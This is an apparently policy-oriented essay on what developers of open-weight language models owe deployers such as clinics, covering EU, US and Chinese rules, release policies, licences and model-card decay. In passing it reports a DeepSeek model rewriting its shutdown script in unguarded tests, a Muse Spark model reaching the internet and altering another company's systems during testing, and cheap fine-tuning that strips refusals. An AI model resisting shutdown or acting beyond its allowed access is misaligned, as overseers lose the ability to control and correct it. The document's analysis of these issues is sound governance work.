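She must not call her model safe for patients. She should also name the exact model she started from, describe her data, and state that she has not checked whether the refusals survived. If she copies the original model card, she should say that its safety results may not apply to her version, because otherwise she would mislead people even if she wrote nothing false herself. Writing this takes her perhaps ten minutes, and no deployer could reconstruct all of this information from the weights. Chae and colleagues point out that safety information often becomes detached from a model as people modify and republish it, so what she writes may be the only record.

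She does not owe anyone a guard model, a set of medical tests or years of updates. If she later hears that clinics are using her model with patients, she should add a prominent warning, because she then knows that people are relying on it in a way she never intended.

A developer who deliberately removes a model's refusals and labels it "uncensored" has misled nobody and has disclosed the most important fact about it. Any objection to publishing the model must therefore rest on the harm it could cause rather than on her duties to deployers. An uncensored copy of a weak model may add almost nothing to what is already available, but if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it would be unacceptable however it was labelled.

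### A company with a guarded service and unguarded weights

A company that runs its own filtered chatbot and publishes the same model's weights without the filters has few of the student's excuses. It can compare the two versions more easily than anyone else, and it benefits if people who like the chatbot assume the download will behave the same way. Its duty not to mislead comes close to a duty to disclose, because saying nothing about the filters would leave in place a false impression that its own chatbot had created.

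In August 2026, according to MacCarthy, Meta was offering Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted service and planning to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 had reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy argues that the plan to publish 1.2 could not excuse Meta from testing it as rigorously as a hosted model. If anything, Meta would have more reason to test it, because it could not correct downloaded copies after a similar incident.

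It is harder to say whether such a company must also give away its filters. It has already built them, so sharing them might take little work, and they would probably help the clinic more than any warning. But they may depend on staff and account records the clinic lacks, and attackers could study a published filter to get past the one on the company's own service. The company can reasonably keep its filters if it tells deployers what they do and how the model performs without them. It should also test the published weights with at least one guard model that deployers can get elsewhere, because selling the guarded version gives it a financial reason to leave people who run their own copy poorly equipped.

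## What the law requires

Of the rules the EU, the United States and China have adopted, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain a model's limits to the people who build on it, but it exempts many developers who publish their models' weights.

Under the Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. A "downstream provider" builds that model into an AI system and sells the system or puts it into use, and a "deployer" uses a system in its work. A clinic that builds a chatbot from downloaded weights is probably both a downstream provider and a deployer. If it buys a finished chatbot from a software company, the company is the downstream provider and the clinic is only a deployer. The difference matters because the Act gives only downstream providers a right to documentation.

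The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That covers almost any chat model a clinic would consider. The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world, even if they give the model away, as long as they offer it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as offering it. The Act therefore covers DeepSeek and OpenAI, but probably not a student who publishes a derivative as a hobby.

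### Article 53 and Annex XII

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 53*, online edition including amendments up to 27 July 2026).

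The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the hardware and software the model works with
- the technical means needed to build it into a system, such as instructions and tools
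- the data used for training, testing and validation, including where it came from and how the developer selected it

No item on the list covers safeguards. A developer could complete it without saying whether the model refuses harmful requests, which languages this was tested in, or how the results change without a filter.

The list is only a minimum, and the documentation as a whole must still give a good understanding of the model's limitations. A clinic could reasonably argue that the model's weak refusals in Somali are a limitation that the documentation must disclose. The developer could reply that the Act does not define "limitations" and that a general warning is enough. The clinic has the better argument only if courts read the word in light of the requirement's purpose, which is to let downstream providers build systems that work.

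### The exemption for open models

Article 53(2) lifts this duty for a model released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, the architecture and "the information on model usage" are public. It also lifts the duty to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

This looks backwards, because the developers it excuses are the ones who cannot filter or repair their models after release.

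The European Commission gives two reasons for exempting open models from some documentation duties, both from the Act's preamble. The first is that open models help research and economic growth, and the second is that a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public already counts as highly transparent. The second reason is weaker for safeguards than for facts such as the number of parameters, which anyone can read from the files. Nobody can look at the weights and see that refusals weaken in long conversations. The Commission accepts a similar point about training data. Publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained on, so open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

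The condition about usage information narrows the exemption considerably. On the Commission's reading, this information must include at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It must also cover the technical means needed to build the model into a system, which may include a suitable configuration for the intended uses. A developer that publishes weights without describing the model's limitations therefore does not qualify for the exemption and must provide the full documentation.

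| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for downstream providers | Yes | No, but usage information must be public | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
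| Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

The exempt route is better for a clinic in one respect. Usage information must be public, so a clinic that bought a finished chatbot can read it too. But exempt developers are not required to provide details about testing data, and they have no express duty to keep the documentation current.

The softening also rests on non-binding Commission guidelines. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could decide that "information on model usage" means little more than instructions for running the model. Even under the Commission's reading, a developer might try to satisfy the condition with one vague sentence about possible mistakes.

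### Which licences qualify

A licence qualifies only if it lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission lists terms that disqualify it: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, a requirement to get an extra licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. A developer may require credit, or require others to share derivatives on the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. It may check users' identities for security reasons.

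Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, should pass easily, but Meta's Llama licences should fail because they require very large companies to ask for separate permission. A developer that places more restrictions on its model therefore owes downstream providers more documentation.

Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission interprets charging broadly, to include free academic use combined with paid commercial use, compulsory support contracts, and hosting the model only on a site with paid advertising. Requiring personal data for access also ends the exemption, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Optional paid services do not count as charging, so a company can give away the weights and sell hosting or premium tools. Large companies that make money this way can therefore still use the exemption, which people often defend as protection for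 volunteers.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show compliance another way.

The code includes a Model Documentation Form that gathers the information required by Annex XII and by a longer annex on records for the authorities. The form shows whether each item is for downstream providers or only for authorities that request it. Signatories keep the form up to date and retain old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market.

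Beyond the form, signatories must publish contact details and answer downstream providers who need more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. They must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. This is the most useful promise for a clinic, which could ask how often the model refuses harmless questions about overdoses. The developer would have to answer if the clinic needed to know this to build its chatbot.

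These measures do not apply to exempt open models. A clinic that downloads one can still write to the developer, but the developer has not promised to reply.

### Open models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this estimate. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Operations used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data also count, and could push the total over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic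 risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Results such as Concordia AI's, which placed DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 behind the best models in dangerous capabilities, might support this argument. The developer cannot avoid the category by citing its safeguards, because the European Commission treats safeguards as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

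The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the added duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets the threshold, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also give downstream providers the Annex XII documentation, whatever the model's licence.

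Some of these duties are hard to apply to open weights. Under the Act, developers should assess risks throughout a model's life, but they cannot observe copies on other people's servers. The AI Office adjusts one duty in the code, so that signatories need to protect the weights from theft only until they publish them.

The code also requires a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release. Signatories send the report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary. The report is about large-scale harms, so a clinic is unlikely to find anything in it about advice on missed doses.

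### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek R1 but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

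The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could stop only the official downloads. Enforcement may also be slower against a foreign developer that uses the open-source exemption, because such a developer does not need a representative in the EU.

Downstream providers, such as a clinic that builds its own chatbot, can complain if they believe that a developer has broken its duties on documentation, copyright or security, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for Yicai. The clinic would have to give reasons, and if the model was exempt, it would first have to show that the developer had not met the conditions for exemption.

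The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not change these duties. The Commission's edition of the Act labels amended passages, and Article 53 has none. The Omnibus did delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. A chatbot that sorts emergency patients by urgency would probably be high-risk, while one that only books appointments would not. Some clinics therefore have longer before they need detailed information from a developer to meet their own duties.

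One of those duties already applies. Since August 2026, a chatbot has had to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission considers a clinic that fine-tunes a model to be a model provider, with documentation of its own to write, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

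If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations. The table applies the rule of thumb to a model with 30 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | Operations | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 30 billion × 1 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰ | More than 5,000 times |
| 1 million tokens, roughly a few thousand nurses' answers | 6 × 30 billion × 1 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | More than 5 million times |

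The clinic would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. If it did not know how much compute was used to train the original model and could not estimate it, it would use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. Even the billion-token run would use only about 1/185 of the lower threshold.

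The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. A modifier whose changes did would have to document only those changes and any new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

The test spares small organisations much paperwork, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed. Cao and colleagues found that refusals had already weakened after 25 training steps. Someone could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing in the table, republish the model and owe no documentation under this test. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk.

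The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. If so, a developer of an open model with systemic risk would struggle to justify a risk assessment that lacks a worst-case fine-tuning test.

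The Commission would also treat a clinic in the EU as the provider of a model if the clinic builds a chatbot on it even though the developer has clearly excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU. Clinics in the EU should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It is binding, but it covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training the model in the earlier example, with 50 billion parameters in use and 30 trillion tokens of data, would take about one-eleventh of the operations in California's threshold.

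Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, stating the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments of those risks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

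SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which fits publishing weights. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer control. Such a requirement was a main complaint about SB 1047, the earlier California bill.

A clinic would learn fairly little from the report that SB 53 requires. A list of supported languages does not show whether the model's refusals work in each of them, and giving one patient a dangerous answer about blood thinners does not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. SB 53 gives legal force to the duty not to mislead only for the largest dangers, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

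New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It does not exempt open weights either. The published frameworks could help people judge a release, but like California's, they are about severe harms.

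### The US federal government

The federal government reviews the safety of some advanced models before release, but the programme is voluntary and officials have published little about it. MacCarthy reported in August 2026 that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared restrictions on Chinese open models. He also considers the programme not truly voluntary, because companies that do not cooperate risk export controls or other intervention.

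The exclusion frees developers of open-weight models from that pressure, but it also deprives deployers of an outside check. A clinic might not have learned anything from the programme, since a government can review a model without publishing the results.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so it threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act only through the courts or Congress.

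The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices and makes no exception for open-weight models. A company could violate this ban by advertising its filtered chatbot's safety scores as those of the downloadable model. The ban does not require a company to run tests or publish a model card.

### China's framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to a notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. The framework is guidance and does not itself create legal duties, but Chinese companies have good reason to take it seriously.

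TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has separate guidelines for model developers, application developers, operators and users. It discusses weaknesses in the safeguards of both open and closed models. Others can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. A closed model's vendor designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders cannot easily audit and users cannot adjust.

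TC260 treats the inability to customise safeguards in closed models as a safety weakness, which is unusual in an official document. Open weights already let deployers make changes, so the passage does not imply that developers of open-weight models should also supply tools for doing so.

According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 recommends that developers of open models work with open-source communities to strengthen rules for disclosing risks, clearly define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, quotes an official who said that China urgently needs regular professional testing of guardrails and testing for hidden backdoors in open-source components. Deployers could use the test results if they were published.

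China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply mainly to those who offer a service to the public in mainland China. A Shanghai clinic that offers patients a chatbot might well be covered, but a developer that only published weights might not be.

| Rule | Binding? | Developers covered | Main disclosure | Open weights treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU | Capabilities and limitations | Yes, with an exemption unless the model has systemic risk |
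| SB 53, California | Yes | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Intended uses, languages and, for large developers, catastrophic risks | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework and incidents | No |
| US federal review | No | Developers of advanced models that take part | None to the public, as far as is known | Yes, apparently excluded |
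| China's Framework 3.0 | No | All, as guidance | Recommendations only | Yes, as a separate kind of risk |

### No law requires customisation tools

None of these laws requires a developer to supply training recipes, guard models or any other means of adjusting a model's safeguards. Annex XII mentions "tools", but the term covers only those a downstream provider needs to build the model into a system, and a model can work in a chatbot without a guard model or a fine-tuning recipe.

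Annex XII requires documentation to cover the format of inputs and outputs and the instructions for use. A deployer cannot run a model such as gpt-oss properly without knowing its message format, so a developer that owes this documentation should have to explain the prompt format. An exempt open developer should have to do the same as part of its usage information.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act might eventually require more. As adopted in 2024, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. In principle, a clinic with a high-risk chatbot could therefore ask an open-weight developer for help. But it is hard to see how this would work when the developer does not know who has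 downloaded its model, and "assistance" need not include tools for customisation.

This gap can make it hard for a clinic to meet its legal duties. The AI Act requires systems that generate text to mark their output in a way that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The developer of a closed model can add these marks on its own service. Tse and colleagues note that people can run open-weight models without any marking, and can remove marks built into the weights. A clinic that builds its own chatbot on an open-weight model may have to find a marking tool elsewhere.

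### Where product liability may reach

A developer that owes no documentation may still be liable for harm. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, and other laws govern liability.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect a student who releases a modified model as a hobby. The exclusion is much less certain to cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services.

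The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so an "as is" clause would not defeat a patient's claim. Instructions and warnings help determine how much safety people could expect, but a manufacturer cannot make a defective product acceptable just by listing everything that might go wrong.

The clinic could also be liable. Someone who builds free software into their own product is responsible for any defects the software introduces, and someone who substantially modifies a product can become its manufacturer. Fine-tuning that weakened a chatbot's refusals might count as a substantial modification, even though it falls millions of times below the AI Act's threshold for becoming a model provider.

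In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. Character.AI ran the service itself, so the decision offers little guidance on the liability of a developer that only published weights. A patient harmed by a self-hosted chatbot would probably sue the clinic first, and the clinic would then have to show what the developer knew and failed to disclose.

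## Company release policies, licences and hosting platforms

Because the law requires so little, a clinic depends heavily on developers' promises, licence terms and what hosting platforms ask of people who upload models.

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its own conduct when no law requires it to. A licence term is a condition the developer sets for people who use the weights. Licence terms mostly restrict the deployer, so a clinic that deploys a model usually can't use the licence to make the developer publish a test result.

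| | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Whoever the law names | Regulators and courts | Fines, orders or damages |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that made it | Usually nobody outside the company | Criticism and lost customers |
| Licence term | Whoever uses or republishes the model | The developer, through the courts | Loss of the right to use the model, or damages |

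A voluntary commitment can gain some legal force. If a company falsely states in a model card that it tested the model under its own policy, the statement may break laws against deceptive trade practices. A clinic that pays a developer for support could also ask the developer to write the commitment into their contract.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 程, for each area DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a release channel reduce the risk enough. Safeguards may be sufficient in one channel but not another, so approval for DeepSeek's own service does not cover a downloadable release, or the reverse.

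DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, and assigns it a tier in each area.

| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
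| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Whatever the tier, DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish without service-level safeguards.

A model's tier depends on what other developers have released. If a rival publishes a stronger model in June, a model rated L2 in May can become L1 without any change to its weights. DeepSeek plans to record each release's contribution to cumulative risk as well as its marginal risk, which could counter this effect if the committee acts on the record.

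V4 Pro 0813 would probably be L1 in every area, because Concordia AI found that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could then publish it without committee approval, even though the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of unguarded cases. DeepSeek does test for such tendencies, but 刘 describes L1 in terms of capability, and a model's capability rank is a poor guide to how it tends to behave.

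The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. This separation should help, but the final decision rests with people whose employer may gain from the release. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

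The policy summary is public, and DeepSeek has promised that each model card will summarise the test results and give the reasons for release. DeepSeek records the L3 safety margin internally and has not committed to publishing the full analysis. It also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Outsiders may therefore learn that DeepSeek found a margin, but not how wide it was or how DeepSeek measured it. They would lack this information for the models where a mistake could do the most harm. DeepSeek could show the analysis to outside reviewers in confidence, as OpenAI did with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

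### Green, yellow and red zones

The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI classifies models by how acceptable their remaining risk is. Its recommendations apply to models near the frontier, not to smaller releases.

| Zone | Release | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable risk | Full release of the weights | Baseline safety practices, model documentation, and monitoring through feedback channels |
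| Yellow: tolerable risk | Restricted or staged | Safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms; access may be limited to vetted researchers, auditors or particular uses |
| Red: unacceptable risk | Suspended or postponed | Re-evaluation before any release |

The green zone also requires the risk to be acceptable for modified copies, including "uncensored" ones, which makes it harder to enter. To check this, a developer would need something like a worst-case fine-tuning test. Tse and colleagues also recommend retesting when the release mode changes, so a good result on a hosted service would not be enough to justify publishing the weights.

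The framework mentions documentation as a condition only in the green zone. For any weights a developer releases, it recommends detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, mainly to help outside researchers examine the model, though a clinic could use the same material.

Developers choose a zone by weighing the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what capabilities an attacker could extract, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and set no numerical cut-offs. This approach allows for differences between countries and models, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones.

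Tse and colleagues write that if a developer moves a model into the red zone after publishing it, the response must come from the wider ecosystem. It would be most useful for the clinic to be warned promptly and told what went wrong and whether to stop using the model.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company had found the model better than planned at discovering security flaws and wanted to strengthen its protections first, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). While only trusted partners had access to the model, Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). So defenders could benefit from the model before everyone had the weights.

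Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the company had added two weeks of safety assessment. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

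The scores in the model card suggest what worried Z.AI. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, compared with 77.2 for its predecessor and 83.6 for the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, but it still trailed the best closed models at this kind of task. Under DeepSeek's policy, evaluators might rate such a model L3 if they gave most weight to finding flaws, but L2 if they gave most weight to exploiting them.

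Z.AI described several layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the training. The two-week delay let Z.AI improve that training and gave defenders a head start, but that is very little time for a hospital to patch old software.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines argues that this kind of staged release should be routine. Whether a release is safe depends on the model and on how well society can defend itself, and both can change. Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse it. The company therefore proposes intermediate steps, such as a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence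 supports.

The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers do. It is weaker for harms that nobody can patch, such as some biological threats. The rule also leaves the company to judge its own evidence, and a company eager to publish could quickly decide that it was good enough.

Staging the release could help the clinic because the developer could add any failures it saw on its own service to the model card before publishing the weights. This would work best if the developer offered early access to some health organisations as well as security companies.

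The large American developers publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss was its first open-weight release since GPT-2. Besides its safety assessment, the company gave a political reason for the release, writing that access to capable American open-weight models "helps expand democratic AI rails", as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes. Google publishes its Gemma models with a list of prohibited uses, and in August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. DeepSeek and Z.AI have proposed explicit rules for deciding when to publish weights, but their criteria differ.

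### What a licence can and cannot do

A permissive licence lets people use, change and republish a model for almost any purpose. Other licences include an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do. The table compares Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, with the licence for Meta's Llama models.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama licence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed, but very large companies need separate permission |
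| Prohibited uses | None in the licence | Listed in a use policy that is part of the licence |
| Republishing a changed copy | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files | Include the licence, which carries the use policy with it |
| Warning end users | Not required | Deployers must disclose known dangers |

Neither licence obliges the developer to describe the limits of the model's safeguards. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who modifies a file to state that they changed it, but not how, or whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Meta's policy forbids practising medicine without a licence. A clinic with licensed staff would still have to decide which of its chatbot's answers count as practising medicine.

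Permissive licences are the most common. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4 per cent had one, while only 21.2 per cent had a use policy mentioned in their model card or licence. The researchers did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, because neither the model cards nor the licences referred to it. A clinic could therefore read everything that came with a Qwen model without learning that the policy existed.

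Adding a use policy to a permissive licence may have little legal effect. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting how the model is used, and Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a separate list of banned uses. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without making sure that users see or accept them. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, because copyright requires a human author. If copyright does not protect the weights, a licence based on it may give the developer little to enforce.

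These doubts probably apply to OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss. They could also be a problem for DeepSeek, which says its licences and acceptable use terms cover the harms in its four risk areas. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which does not restrict uses. To restrict them, it would need separate terms, which would have the same enforcement problems, or a different licence for its riskier models.

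Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 allows commercial use, fine-tuning and local installation, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. The review requirement targets a few companies that could spread the model widely and that Z.AI could easily identify, and does not affect a clinic or a criminal working alone.

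Even a valid licence is hard to enforce when the developer cannot see who is using the model, and criminals are unlikely to obey it. A use policy is more likely to influence a clinic, which has a reputation to protect and access to legal advice, but the clinic cannot learn from a ban on diagnostic use how often the model's diagnoses are wrong.

### Whether terms survive copying

Deployers often download a derivative instead of the developer's original model. One person might fine-tune a model on medical text, another might merge the result with a different model, and a third might compress the merged model to run on cheaper hardware. A clinic that deploys the compressed version might not see the original model's terms and warnings, because any of the three could have left them out.

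The largest study of this problem is *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026). They collected records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between models and their derivatives. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. They used a program to find such restrictions in the licence texts. In a check against 200 licences reviewed by hand, 96 per cent of the restrictions the program flagged were real, and it found 91 per cent of those present.

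The share of descendant models that still showed visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. If the share starts at 100 per cent and falls at this rate, about 59 per cent of models would still show a restriction after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. The clinic's compressed medical model would therefore have roughly a one-in-five chance of still showing the original restriction.

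Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could determine from public records which terms applied to a derivative. They define the "governance horizon" as the point at which this becomes impossible for at least 80 per cent of models, and they found it at seven steps. But most models were already affected after one step, when the records were sufficient for only 38 per cent. That share rose somewhat over the next few steps, then fell to 26 per cent at step six and 9 per cent at step seven.

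Licence restrictions persisted better in software packages than in models. Xu and colleagues followed Python packages that depended on others with strict licences. The average strictness of their licences fell by more than half over two steps, then roughly levelled off. A package usually lists its dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas a model can inherit everything its parent learned without naming the parent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers measured the strictness of licences for packages but the presence of restrictions for models.

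Restrictions are even less likely to reach finished products. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written specifically for AI models, many of which prohibit certain uses, were kept in only 4.2 per cent of cases where someone built a model into an application. The original developer's terms may still apply in law, but the people using the application may never see them.

These studies tracked licences, not warnings about safeguards, so they provide only indirect evidence about model cards. Warnings may well disappear faster than licences, since people who republish a model have a legal reason to keep the licence but often none to keep the test results. Xu and colleagues also studied one platform at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether the problem is getting worse.

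A clinic that cannot tell which model a derivative came from, or which safety tests someone has repeated on it, would be better off starting from the developer's original weights. Chae and colleagues suggest rewriting Apache 2.0 to require anyone who republishes a model to pass on its model card instead of the usual copyright notice. This would help deployers trace a model's history, but many people would ignore the new licence, as they do existing ones.

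### What hosting platforms ask for, and what they could enforce

Hugging Face provides a template for model cards, with a machine-readable section at the top. The platform has made publishing a card normal, and nearly every popular model has one. But the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, so a developer can leave out everything the clinic most needs to know. Modifiers can also name the parent model and the training data in the card, but only 7.1 per cent of models on the platform declare their training data this way, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.

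Tse and colleagues describe Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as the places where oversight of open-weight models happens in practice, because outsiders can find and compare models and documents there. Platforms can also remove a model, make it harder to find or require people to request access. These measures affect every visitor, so a platform's rules are much easier to apply than a licence that the developer must enforce one user at a time.

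A platform could check whether each model card lists a parent model, the safety tests the developer ran, and whether those tests used a filter, though it cannot realistically verify the claims in two million cards. It could accept "not tested" as an answer, so that a student could fill in the fields in a few minutes, and it could prominently display any left blank. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the most downloaded models.

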